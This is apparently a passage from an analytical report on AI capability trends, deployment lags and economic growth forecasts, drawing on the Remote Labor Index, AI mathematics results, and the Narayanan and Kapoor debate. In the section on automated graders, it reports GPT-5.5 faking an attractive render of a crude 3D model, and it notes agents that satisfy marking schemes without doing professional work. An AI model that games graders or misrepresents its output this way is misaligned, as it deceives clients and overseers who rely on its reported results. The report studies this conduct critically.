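*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests a much wider range of work, including design, architecture, animation and audio. It contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Each project includes the original instructions, the files needed for the work and the product the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

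An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two products and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that an agent could satisfy every item and still produce unprofessional work, particularly in design.

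The index excludes physical work, projects that require contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Its projects are therefore well defined at the start, although judging the results is open-ended. Freelancers also have to work out what a client wants, and a high automation rate on the index would not show that AI can do this.

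In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI (The Decoder reported 16.1%). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than sixteen times the October 2025 rate.

Better models account for only part of this gain. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a critic to review its work. It let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, not far below the median cost of $200 when a person did the work. But a client would also want the best available setup, so the part of the gain that came from the tools is real too.

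The results make time horizons look much less general. GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, but in Anthropic's table it completes about 21% of the projects, even though half of all the projects took a person 11.5 hours or less. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that agents didn't fail more often on projects that took people longer. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a person needs is a good guide to difficulty within software, but it barely predicted difficulty across this wider range of work.

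### Open problems in mathematics

Models have advanced furthest in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, AI was reported to have matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. It very roughly estimates the cost of computation at $100 to $1,000 per result.

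On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

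In djbinder's count, a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a fast machine could find by trying many cases, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 21%. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes two of OpenAI's solutions as "deeply creative". They applied a technique from Sauer's own work to two problems that, in Sauer's view, could hardly be further apart.

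OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced a result on about 9% of them. That rate would be unacceptable in accounting, but in mathematics a failed attempt wastes only computing time, as long as somebody can tell a good proof from a bad one. A program called Lean can do this automatically for proofs written in its formal language. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Easy checking makes an unreliable system very useful, which is a large part of why mathematics moved so fast.

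Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. On the day the Riemann hypothesis was settled, METR reported that its staff had found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Alpöge used internal models and METR tested public ones, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. The theorems also may not change the economy soon. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some of their ideas would prove valuable once people understood them.

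### Whether more training closes the gaps

Critics of the second premise, that falling loss brings general ability, can point to a system that settles famous conjectures but can't design a useful test. They can argue that the system has many separate skills that developers happened to train, rather than general ability.

The argument has a plausible mechanism. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on verifiable tasks, so models should improve fastest at work that a program can check. Such tasks are plentiful in mathematics and programming, but the value of a new research direction may take a year to emerge, and experts may still disagree about it. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses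 to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their own first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by agents, are consistent with this. If the argument is right, the weakest abilities will improve slowly and fall further behind the strongest ones, however much compute developers add.

Developers could try to get around the problem by training a model to act as the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. But it passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and current models are still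 weak at operating that kind of software. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would probably make things worse, because it would reward more convincing fakes. Still, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. Training can work without accurate pass rates as long as better attempts score higher, so an imperfect grader might help for a while.

Supporters of scaling expect models' weakest abilities to follow the same path as the strong ones after a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. On this view, models should be designing tests that METR's staff find useful within a few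 years.

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that the boundary is moving. Its automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, even though no program can yet grade its projects reliably. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only at what a computer can check. It fits better with the weaker claim that checkable skills, such as operating a design program correctly, carry over to work that people have to judge. But the projects come with clear instructions, so this evidence doesn't cover deciding what is worth doing.

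AI systems can improve at every task while the gap between their strongest and weakest abilities widens. METR estimated that self-driving was improving by about 0.6 doublings a year, whereas an ability that doubles every four months goes through three doublings a year. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows about fivefold each year. If the rates were equal, the weaker ability would stay a fixed number of years behind, but with unequal rates it falls further behind every year. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the exponential rates were very different.

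No one knows how quickly judgement is improving, because METR's new tasks have no earlier results to compare with. A pass-or-fail score of zero also reveals very little, since the tests that METR's staff rejected may have been nearly good enough or nowhere close. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues could already see steady improvement when the Remote Labor Index stood at 2.5%, because they had evaluators compare one agent's work with another's.

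Uneven performance at a single moment therefore doesn't refute the second premise, which is about what happens as training grows. An ability that stayed flat over several generations of models while their loss fell would be strong evidence against it. Open-ended work, which relies on judgement, may be the fairest test. If reinforcement learning mostly improves performance on tasks that a program can check, progress in judgement has to come largely from pre-training, and so should depend more closely on loss.

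Unevenness is a bigger problem for forecasts that extrapolate from the best results. Human-level general capability covers nearly all cognitive tasks, so the abilities that improve most slowly determine when it arrives. They also limit how much a business gains from automating the rest of a job. A tenfold improvement takes about thirteen months at three doublings a year, but five and a half years at the pace METR found for self-driving.

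## Why deployment may lag behind capability

The fifth premise of the scaling view is that transformation follows quickly once AI can do the work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, meaning that people can keep it under control as a tool and that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

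Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "transformative". That is a lower bar than Karnofsky's definition, since the internet hasn't changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If AI follows the same course as the internet, they will have been right, but transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense won't have arrived.

### Four steps from invention to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their argument from an older theory of how innovations spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path into four steps.

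| Step | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work that makes a capability useful | Studies of how much a product helps people |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Time to learn, and safety | Surveys |
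| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

On invention, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and may now be neglecting alternatives to transformers in the same way. But they say their conclusion would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because the delay comes from the other three steps.

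Product development takes time because a model that does well on tests must still be turned into something people can use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A social network's recommendation system has a general learning model at its core, yet people still had to write up to a million lines of ordinary code around it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, replies that AI now writes much of that surrounding code, including about 90% of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. AI is still unreliable, but turning a model into a product now takes less human work, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was.

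Early adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize their thesis as a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. They also distinguish deployment, which means making a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. A company can now deploy a capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight. They think this difference explains why AI seems to spread faster than earlier technologies. In the 1990s, a family could put off deciding about the internet until computers got cheaper. Today, anyone who hears of a new use for AI has to decide at once whether to try it, and they say people usually decide not to.

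Adaptation is the hardest step to predict because it often needs many people to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which no airline can modernize by buying better software. It still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

The guide calls the causal chain "a very weak claim", almost a tautology, and in that form it's hard to dispute. Even the most enthusiastic forecaster accepts that somebody has to use an AI system before it changes anything. But the four steps in the chain could still happen quickly. The forecast of decades depends on how long each step takes, which the existence of the chain doesn't establish.

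The guide also says that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By that standard, the mathematical results of 2026 don't count against the thesis, but evidence about how people and organisations respond to capable AI could.

### Safety, and people who don't wait

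Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limits how quickly AI is adopted for work where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier research, they and their colleagues listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will be mistreated. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used transformers. Simple models are easier to inspect, and it's hard to test a complicated one for every situation that might arise.

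Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical records software company, made the tool, which looked accurate in internal tests. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes an outside evaluation in which it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts on thousands who didn't. Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and hadn't calibrated the tool for their own patients. If Epic is right, the tool may be better than it appeared in the evaluation, but Narayanan and Kapoor's wider point gets stronger, because a tool that every hospital has to calibrate can't spread as fast as one that hospitals only need to download.

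Members of the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the speed of adoption. A hospital needed approval from its medical director, millions of dollars, technicians and training sessions to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

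Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey with a very different result. About 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two studies evidently differed in their questions or in the doctors they sampled. The guide adds that much medical use of AI is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes, and that a second opinion from an unreliable system can still help catch errors.

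The AI Futures Project seems right that institutions can't keep AI out of risky fields. When individuals use AI on their own, they speed up early adoption but do much less to speed up adaptation. A doctor who consults a chatbot still sees the patient, reads the answer and takes responsibility for the treatment, so the hospital needs as many doctors as before. The large savings would come from letting the system treat some patients by itself, which a doctor can't arrange privately because of malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation.

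The AI Futures Project also objects to measuring AI's importance by hours of use, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That's a fair point about decisions, because a minister's adviser could get a bad policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It's a weaker point about productivity, because a tool people barely use at work can't save much working time unless it replaces a long job with a very short one.

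The *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI developers, the government and the military, so it doesn't require most of the economy to adopt AI. Developers know their own models well and face few rules about using them internally, so they avoid most of the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals.

### Tacit knowledge and learning from use

Much of what an organisation knows is tacit. Nobody has written it down, and some of it may be hard to put into words. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* borrows the writer Dan Wang's point that a detailed recipe and a well-equipped kitchen won't enable someone who has never cooked to make a great dish. In a building firm, the owner may know which supplier delivers late and which client disputes every final invoice. A model can't learn such things from the web, and they may not be in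 the firm's files either.

Other useful knowledge is written down, but developers can't train on it. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that goes through Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions one by one, lists trade secrets, privacy and security concerns, and regulation among the reasons.

New employees also lack this tacit knowledge, and they pick it up within months. An AI system that could watch the work, ask questions and remember the answers should be able to do the same. Whether current methods can produce a system that learns on the job this way is disputed, and that dispute falls under the third premise. If such a system is built, tacit knowledge will delay deployment by months in most firms. Otherwise, each firm will have to write down what its employees know, and some employees won't want to help.

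Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers also need feedback from real use to improve their systems. Narayanan says, "Learning from the internet is over." They contrast the game-playing program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after hours of playing against itself, with driverless cars, which took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could put each version on the road to gather experience. Cautious users wait for a product to improve before they adopt it, which delays the feedback needed to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect societies to refuse to let developers quickly run experiments that involve people, such as those in drug testing and economic policy.

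The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI learns too little from each example, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It sees nothing that prevents future systems from learning as efficiently as people or more so. It adds that ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day, which is a lot of feedback to learn from.

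This reply works best where results come back quickly. A better learner needs fewer hours of driving and fewer conversations with customers, but it can't make a result arrive sooner. If a trial has to show that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, even a perfect learner has to wait five years, unless it can find a reliable early sign or simulate the outcome. The same is true of a new teaching method or a change in tax law. The need for feedback should therefore delay AI by very different amounts in different fields, and a single figure such as "decades" hides those differences.

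### Electricity in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical model is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. According to History News Network's *Paul David*, light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

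A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Owners first used electricity to drive the old equipment. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes this "group drive", in which one motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. Owners could keep their buildings and machinery, but production stayed much the same.

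The big gains came from "unit drive", which put a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the factory faster. They could build single-storey factories with lighter walls, since there were no shafts to hold up, and they could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole shift from water and steam power to motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930.

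In 1919, nearly forty years after the first generating stations, electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing. By 1929, it supplied nearly 80%. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

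David and Wright attribute the delay and the surge to several causes. Owners had no reason to replace factories that still worked. Electricity became much cheaper only after 1914, when large regional utilities replaced generators in individual plants, which required political changes as well as engineering. Wages also rose sharply once war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. The productivity surge came from all of these together, so forty years can't be treated as the natural time for a technology to spread.

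Some of these causes have no close equivalent in AI. A firm can subscribe to an AI service without demolishing a building, and the price of a given level of AI performance falls several-fold each year. But firms adopting AI do still need to reorganise work. The history also only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it shows a long delay followed by a sudden surge rather than steady, gradual change. The surge was modest by the standards of the scaling view, with productivity across the whole private economy rising by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

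### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the same idea into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology pays off only after firms have invested in new processes, training and ways of doing business. These investments are costly, but national statistics mostly don't count them as output, because nobody sells them.

Suppose a firm has 20 people and sells 100 units a year. It takes four people off their normal work to redesign the business around AI, and sales fall to 80. Statisticians record a 20% drop in productivity, even though the four are producing something of lasting value. Once they finish, they return to their normal work, and sales rise to 150. Measured productivity rises 88% from its low point, although sales are only 50% above the original 100. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs,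 roughly in a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software would make American productivity 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017. The correction is large, but it built up over decades.

The J-curve supports the deployment-gap view by explaining why even a successful technology takes time to show results. It also makes that view harder to test, because weak productivity figures could mean either that AI does little or that firms are investing heavily in ways the statistics miss. Economists would have to look for the investments themselves, such as staff time spent redesigning work, to tell which is happening. If firms buy AI subscriptions but don't change how they work, the J-curve gives no reason to expect productivity to rise later.

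### Whether AI can fit itself into the workplace

Supporters of fast transformation reply that AI, unlike a motor, can adapt to a workplace instead of forcing the workplace to adapt. *Lab vs. Life* raises this possibility, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI already adapts this way. The project says a lawyer can consult AI much as she would a paralegal, with almost no integration effort, because AI is general and in some ways resembles a person.

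This kind of use resembles group drive, in which owners of early electric factories attached a motor to the existing shafts. This was easy to do, but they gained little until they rearranged the factory. The law firm likewise adds a new source of help while keeping its hours, fees and division of work. AI is easy to add to existing work, which explains why so many people try it and why the economy can look unchanged afterwards.

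The comparison with electric motors no longer holds once AI can do the reorganizing. A sufficiently capable AI system could study how a firm works, draw up a new structure, write the software and train the staff. Much of the hidden investment in the J-curve is skilled work of this sort, so AI could lower its cost as well as raise its return. People would still have to agree to the plan, including some who would lose their jobs.

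*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a broader objection to the comparison with electricity, arguing that all earlier technologies helped people think or act, whereas AI does the thinking itself. It accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow institutions, but replies that slow adoption is evidence only about the institutions, not the technology they are adopting. It also warns against reasoning from past false alarms, because that reasoning would rule out any change larger than those before it.

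That is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't show how long the delay will be. How soon the economy changes depends directly on how quickly institutions move. The essay nearly concedes this when it says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

### Competition

A firm that puts off using AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies willing to break rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could outcompete everyone else. A new firm also has no existing operations to protect, so it can organise itself around AI from the start, much as the new plants of the 1920s did with unit drive.

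Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to favour caution as well, because customers, courts and insurers punish firms whose systems make expensive mistakes. They predict that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. This seems plausible for an airline but less so for a marketing agency, whose mistakes cost little.

Competition speeds adoption most where new firms can enter. It can't modernise air traffic control, which has no competitors. The Gradient mentions London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. It also argues that housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of the American economy, are heavily regulated and involve a lot of physical work.

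Competition can also spread AI without making anyone better off. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites legal services and scientific research as fields where competitors use their extra productivity to outdo each other. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many pages, they may both have to, even though there is still only one case to decide. The Gradient describes a homeowner who takes five minutes to write a 1,000-page objection to a planning application with GPT-4, and somebody then has to answer it. In such cases adoption would be fast and the statistics on AI use would look impressive, but the economic effect would be close to zero or even negative.

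### Bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose AI takes over 90% of all working time at no cost, people do the other 10% no faster than before, and every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Everyone whose work AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks, so ten times as many people do them and output rises tenfold. Better AI cannot raise output further unless it takes over more of the work. If AI takes over only half of working time, output doubles. The limit is 1 divided by the share of working time that AI has not taken over.

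These figures are maximums because they assume that a redundant copywriter can become a nurse or a bricklayer. If nobody could change jobs, the tasks still done by people would keep total output where it was, however much the machines produced.

The Gradient illustrates the argument with an economy that produces only articles and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction. If people used to spend half their time on each, what once took a year now takes 0.5 + 0.5/100, or 0.505 years, so output only roughly doubles.

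Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. If buildings stay expensive while articles become almost free, people may own fewer buildings and read more. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio between the quantities of two things changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, the two go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other.

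A standard formula shows how this affects output:

Y = [s × A^r + (1 − s) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A is the amount of work done on automated tasks, and H is the amount done on the tasks people still do, each as a multiple of its level before automation. The share of working time that AI takes over is s. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, H is 1/(1 − s). If half the work is automated (s = 0.5), A is 100 and σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and H is 2. Output is then 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/2), or 3.9 times what it was.

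The table shows how much output rises, first if machines do 100 times as much of the automated work as people did, and then if they do an unlimited amount.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half automated, machines do 100× | Half automated, no limit | 90% automated, machines do 100× | 90% automated, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 2× | 10× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 3.9× | 4× | 53× | 100× |
| 1 | 14× | No ceiling | 79× | No ceiling |
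| 2 | 33× | No ceiling | 87× | No ceiling |

The remaining human work always limits output if the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work is below 1, but at 1 or above, enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. Output also depends on the share of work that AI takes over. If AI does 90% of the work and machines can do 100 times as much, an elasticity of 0.5 or higher would lead to a very large rise in output.

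The history of prices suggests an elasticity below 1 between large parts of the economy. Technology has made food and televisions much cheaper, while health care and education have become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of people's income. If people could easily substitute the cheaper goods for the more expensive ones, they would have spent a larger share on the cheaper goods. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. It may not hold for AI, which could improve health care and education directly, but it is evidence against the bottom two rows of the table.

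### Growth estimates on one scale

Economists' forecasts of AI's economic effect range from almost none to the fastest growth in history. Much of the disagreement is about what share of work AI will take over and how soon.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu started from studies suggesting that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total rise in productivity of about 0.66% over the decade.

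Acemoglu's result depends little on the elasticity of substitution. If AI did his 4.6% of tasks for free and in unlimited quantities, output would rise by about 5% at an elasticity of 0 and 10% at 0.5. A much larger forecast requires AI to take over many more tasks. Acemoglu based the 4.6% on what AI of the GPT-4 generation could do. Models have improved enormously since, so the figure looks too low as an estimate of what AI can do, but it could still be about right for what firms will have automated by 2034.

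Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, allows for much more automation but expects the remaining tasks to hold growth back. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, he and two co-authors argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones calls these tasks weak links, and in the table's terms he assumes an elasticity below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and Christopher Tonetti model automation as spreading gradually through both production and research. Growth speeds up in their model, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher in 2060.

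The same reasoning applies to research. The Gradient describes a hypothetical scientist who has to summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, the scientist still has to pipette before writing the next paper.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers what happens if AI can do all the work, so that no weak links remain. The ceiling then disappears at every elasticity. The economy can produce AI workers, so more output pays for more of them, and they produce more output and more new ideas. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, enough to double the economy every 2.6 years. Trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year.

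In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged that most of these objections probably wouldn't prevent it, but that nobody should be highly confident it will happen. Their conclusion applies to AI that can broadly replace human labour. Even with human-level general capability, physical work would remain a bottleneck until robots could do it.

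The estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they consider different amounts of automation. Acemoglu has AI taking over about 5% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti have it slowly taking over most of them, and Davidson asks what happens once it has taken over all of them. With strict bottlenecks, automating 99% of work instead of 90% lets output rise at most a hundredfold instead of tenfold, so small disagreements about the last few tasks produce huge differences in the forecasts. Tasks are also hard to count. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody has identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain this growth, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

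Bottlenecks also limit how far output can rise, not how fast. A tenfold rise would mean growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, which is close to Davidson's threshold, but 4.7% a year if it took fifty. Growth would slow again once automation reached its limit. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of effect to that of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. They contrast it with the longer-lasting effect of the dynamo, which generates electricity.

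Bottlenecks alone therefore can't support the deployment-gap view. Even with strict bottlenecks, an economy that automated 90% of its work within a decade would change faster than any in history. Anyone who expects a slow transformation has to believe either that AI will take over a much smaller share of the work or that organisations will take decades to hand it over.

### Bottlenecks that people can remove

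In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani restated the argument when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Their four theses don't include a timeline in years.

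Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. For example, some people expect advanced AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. If a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery would cut the total time by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reasoning, but they also want to know what prevents researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures without giving up safety.

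This makes the deployment-gap view more useful for guiding policy but less reliable as a forecast. If people can remove bottlenecks, the length of the gap depends partly on how hard they try, and they will try harder as the benefits they are missing grow. A cure that existed only on paper would put regulators under pressure they have rarely faced. *AI 2027* goes further and predicts that advanced AI will itself help influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues instead that AI can't overcome external limits by improving its own design, though Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the drug example, cutting the trials from eight years to four would save as much time as making discovery instant, and could happen without further progress in AI.

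## How far use and economic effects have followed capability

A building firm could be said to have adopted AI if its owner has a chatbot on her phone, if its staff use one for hours every week, if it has changed who does what because of AI, or if it builds more houses or employs fewer people as a result. News reports tend to call all four "adoption", but the size of the deployment gap in late 2026 depends on which one is measured.

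### Access

Individuals got access first. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) reports a billion monthly users for Google's app. Both figures are the companies' own counts, and they can't be added because many people use both products.

Firms have moved more slowly. The best source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau questions 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of firms had used AI in some part of the business during the previous two weeks, and by early October 2026, 24.6% had, according to the survey results reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.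 If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

The wording of the question strongly affects the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the figure jumped to about 18% when the question covered every business function. That increase is as large as a year of real growth in use. In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. This change seems to have had little effect, since the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

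Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as described by TechInformed, found that in 2023 firms overestimated how fast they would take up AI, but by late 2025 their predictions were nearly right. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use in November was 25%, slightly above that range.

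Other surveys give much higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of workers rather than firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with two commercial ones, from the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey.

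| Who or what counts as using AI | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more staff | Average to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US firms, weighted by number of staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
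| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published in early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

Most American firms are very small, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share using AI is higher when researchers count staff instead of firms. A company with 10,000 employees also counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI. Workers can use a chatbot without their employer knowing, which further raises the share of workers who use AI.

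The commercial figures are the weakest evidence. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people, 36% of whom worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's payment records are more reliable than people's recollections, but they cover only its own customers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, describes Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses", which goes well beyond what the sample supports.

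### Intensity of use

More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. If someone who works 40 hours a week gets twice as much done during those 1.5 hours, their weekly output rises by less than 4%. If everyone used AI this much, a survey of access would show full adoption, but the economy would hardly look different.

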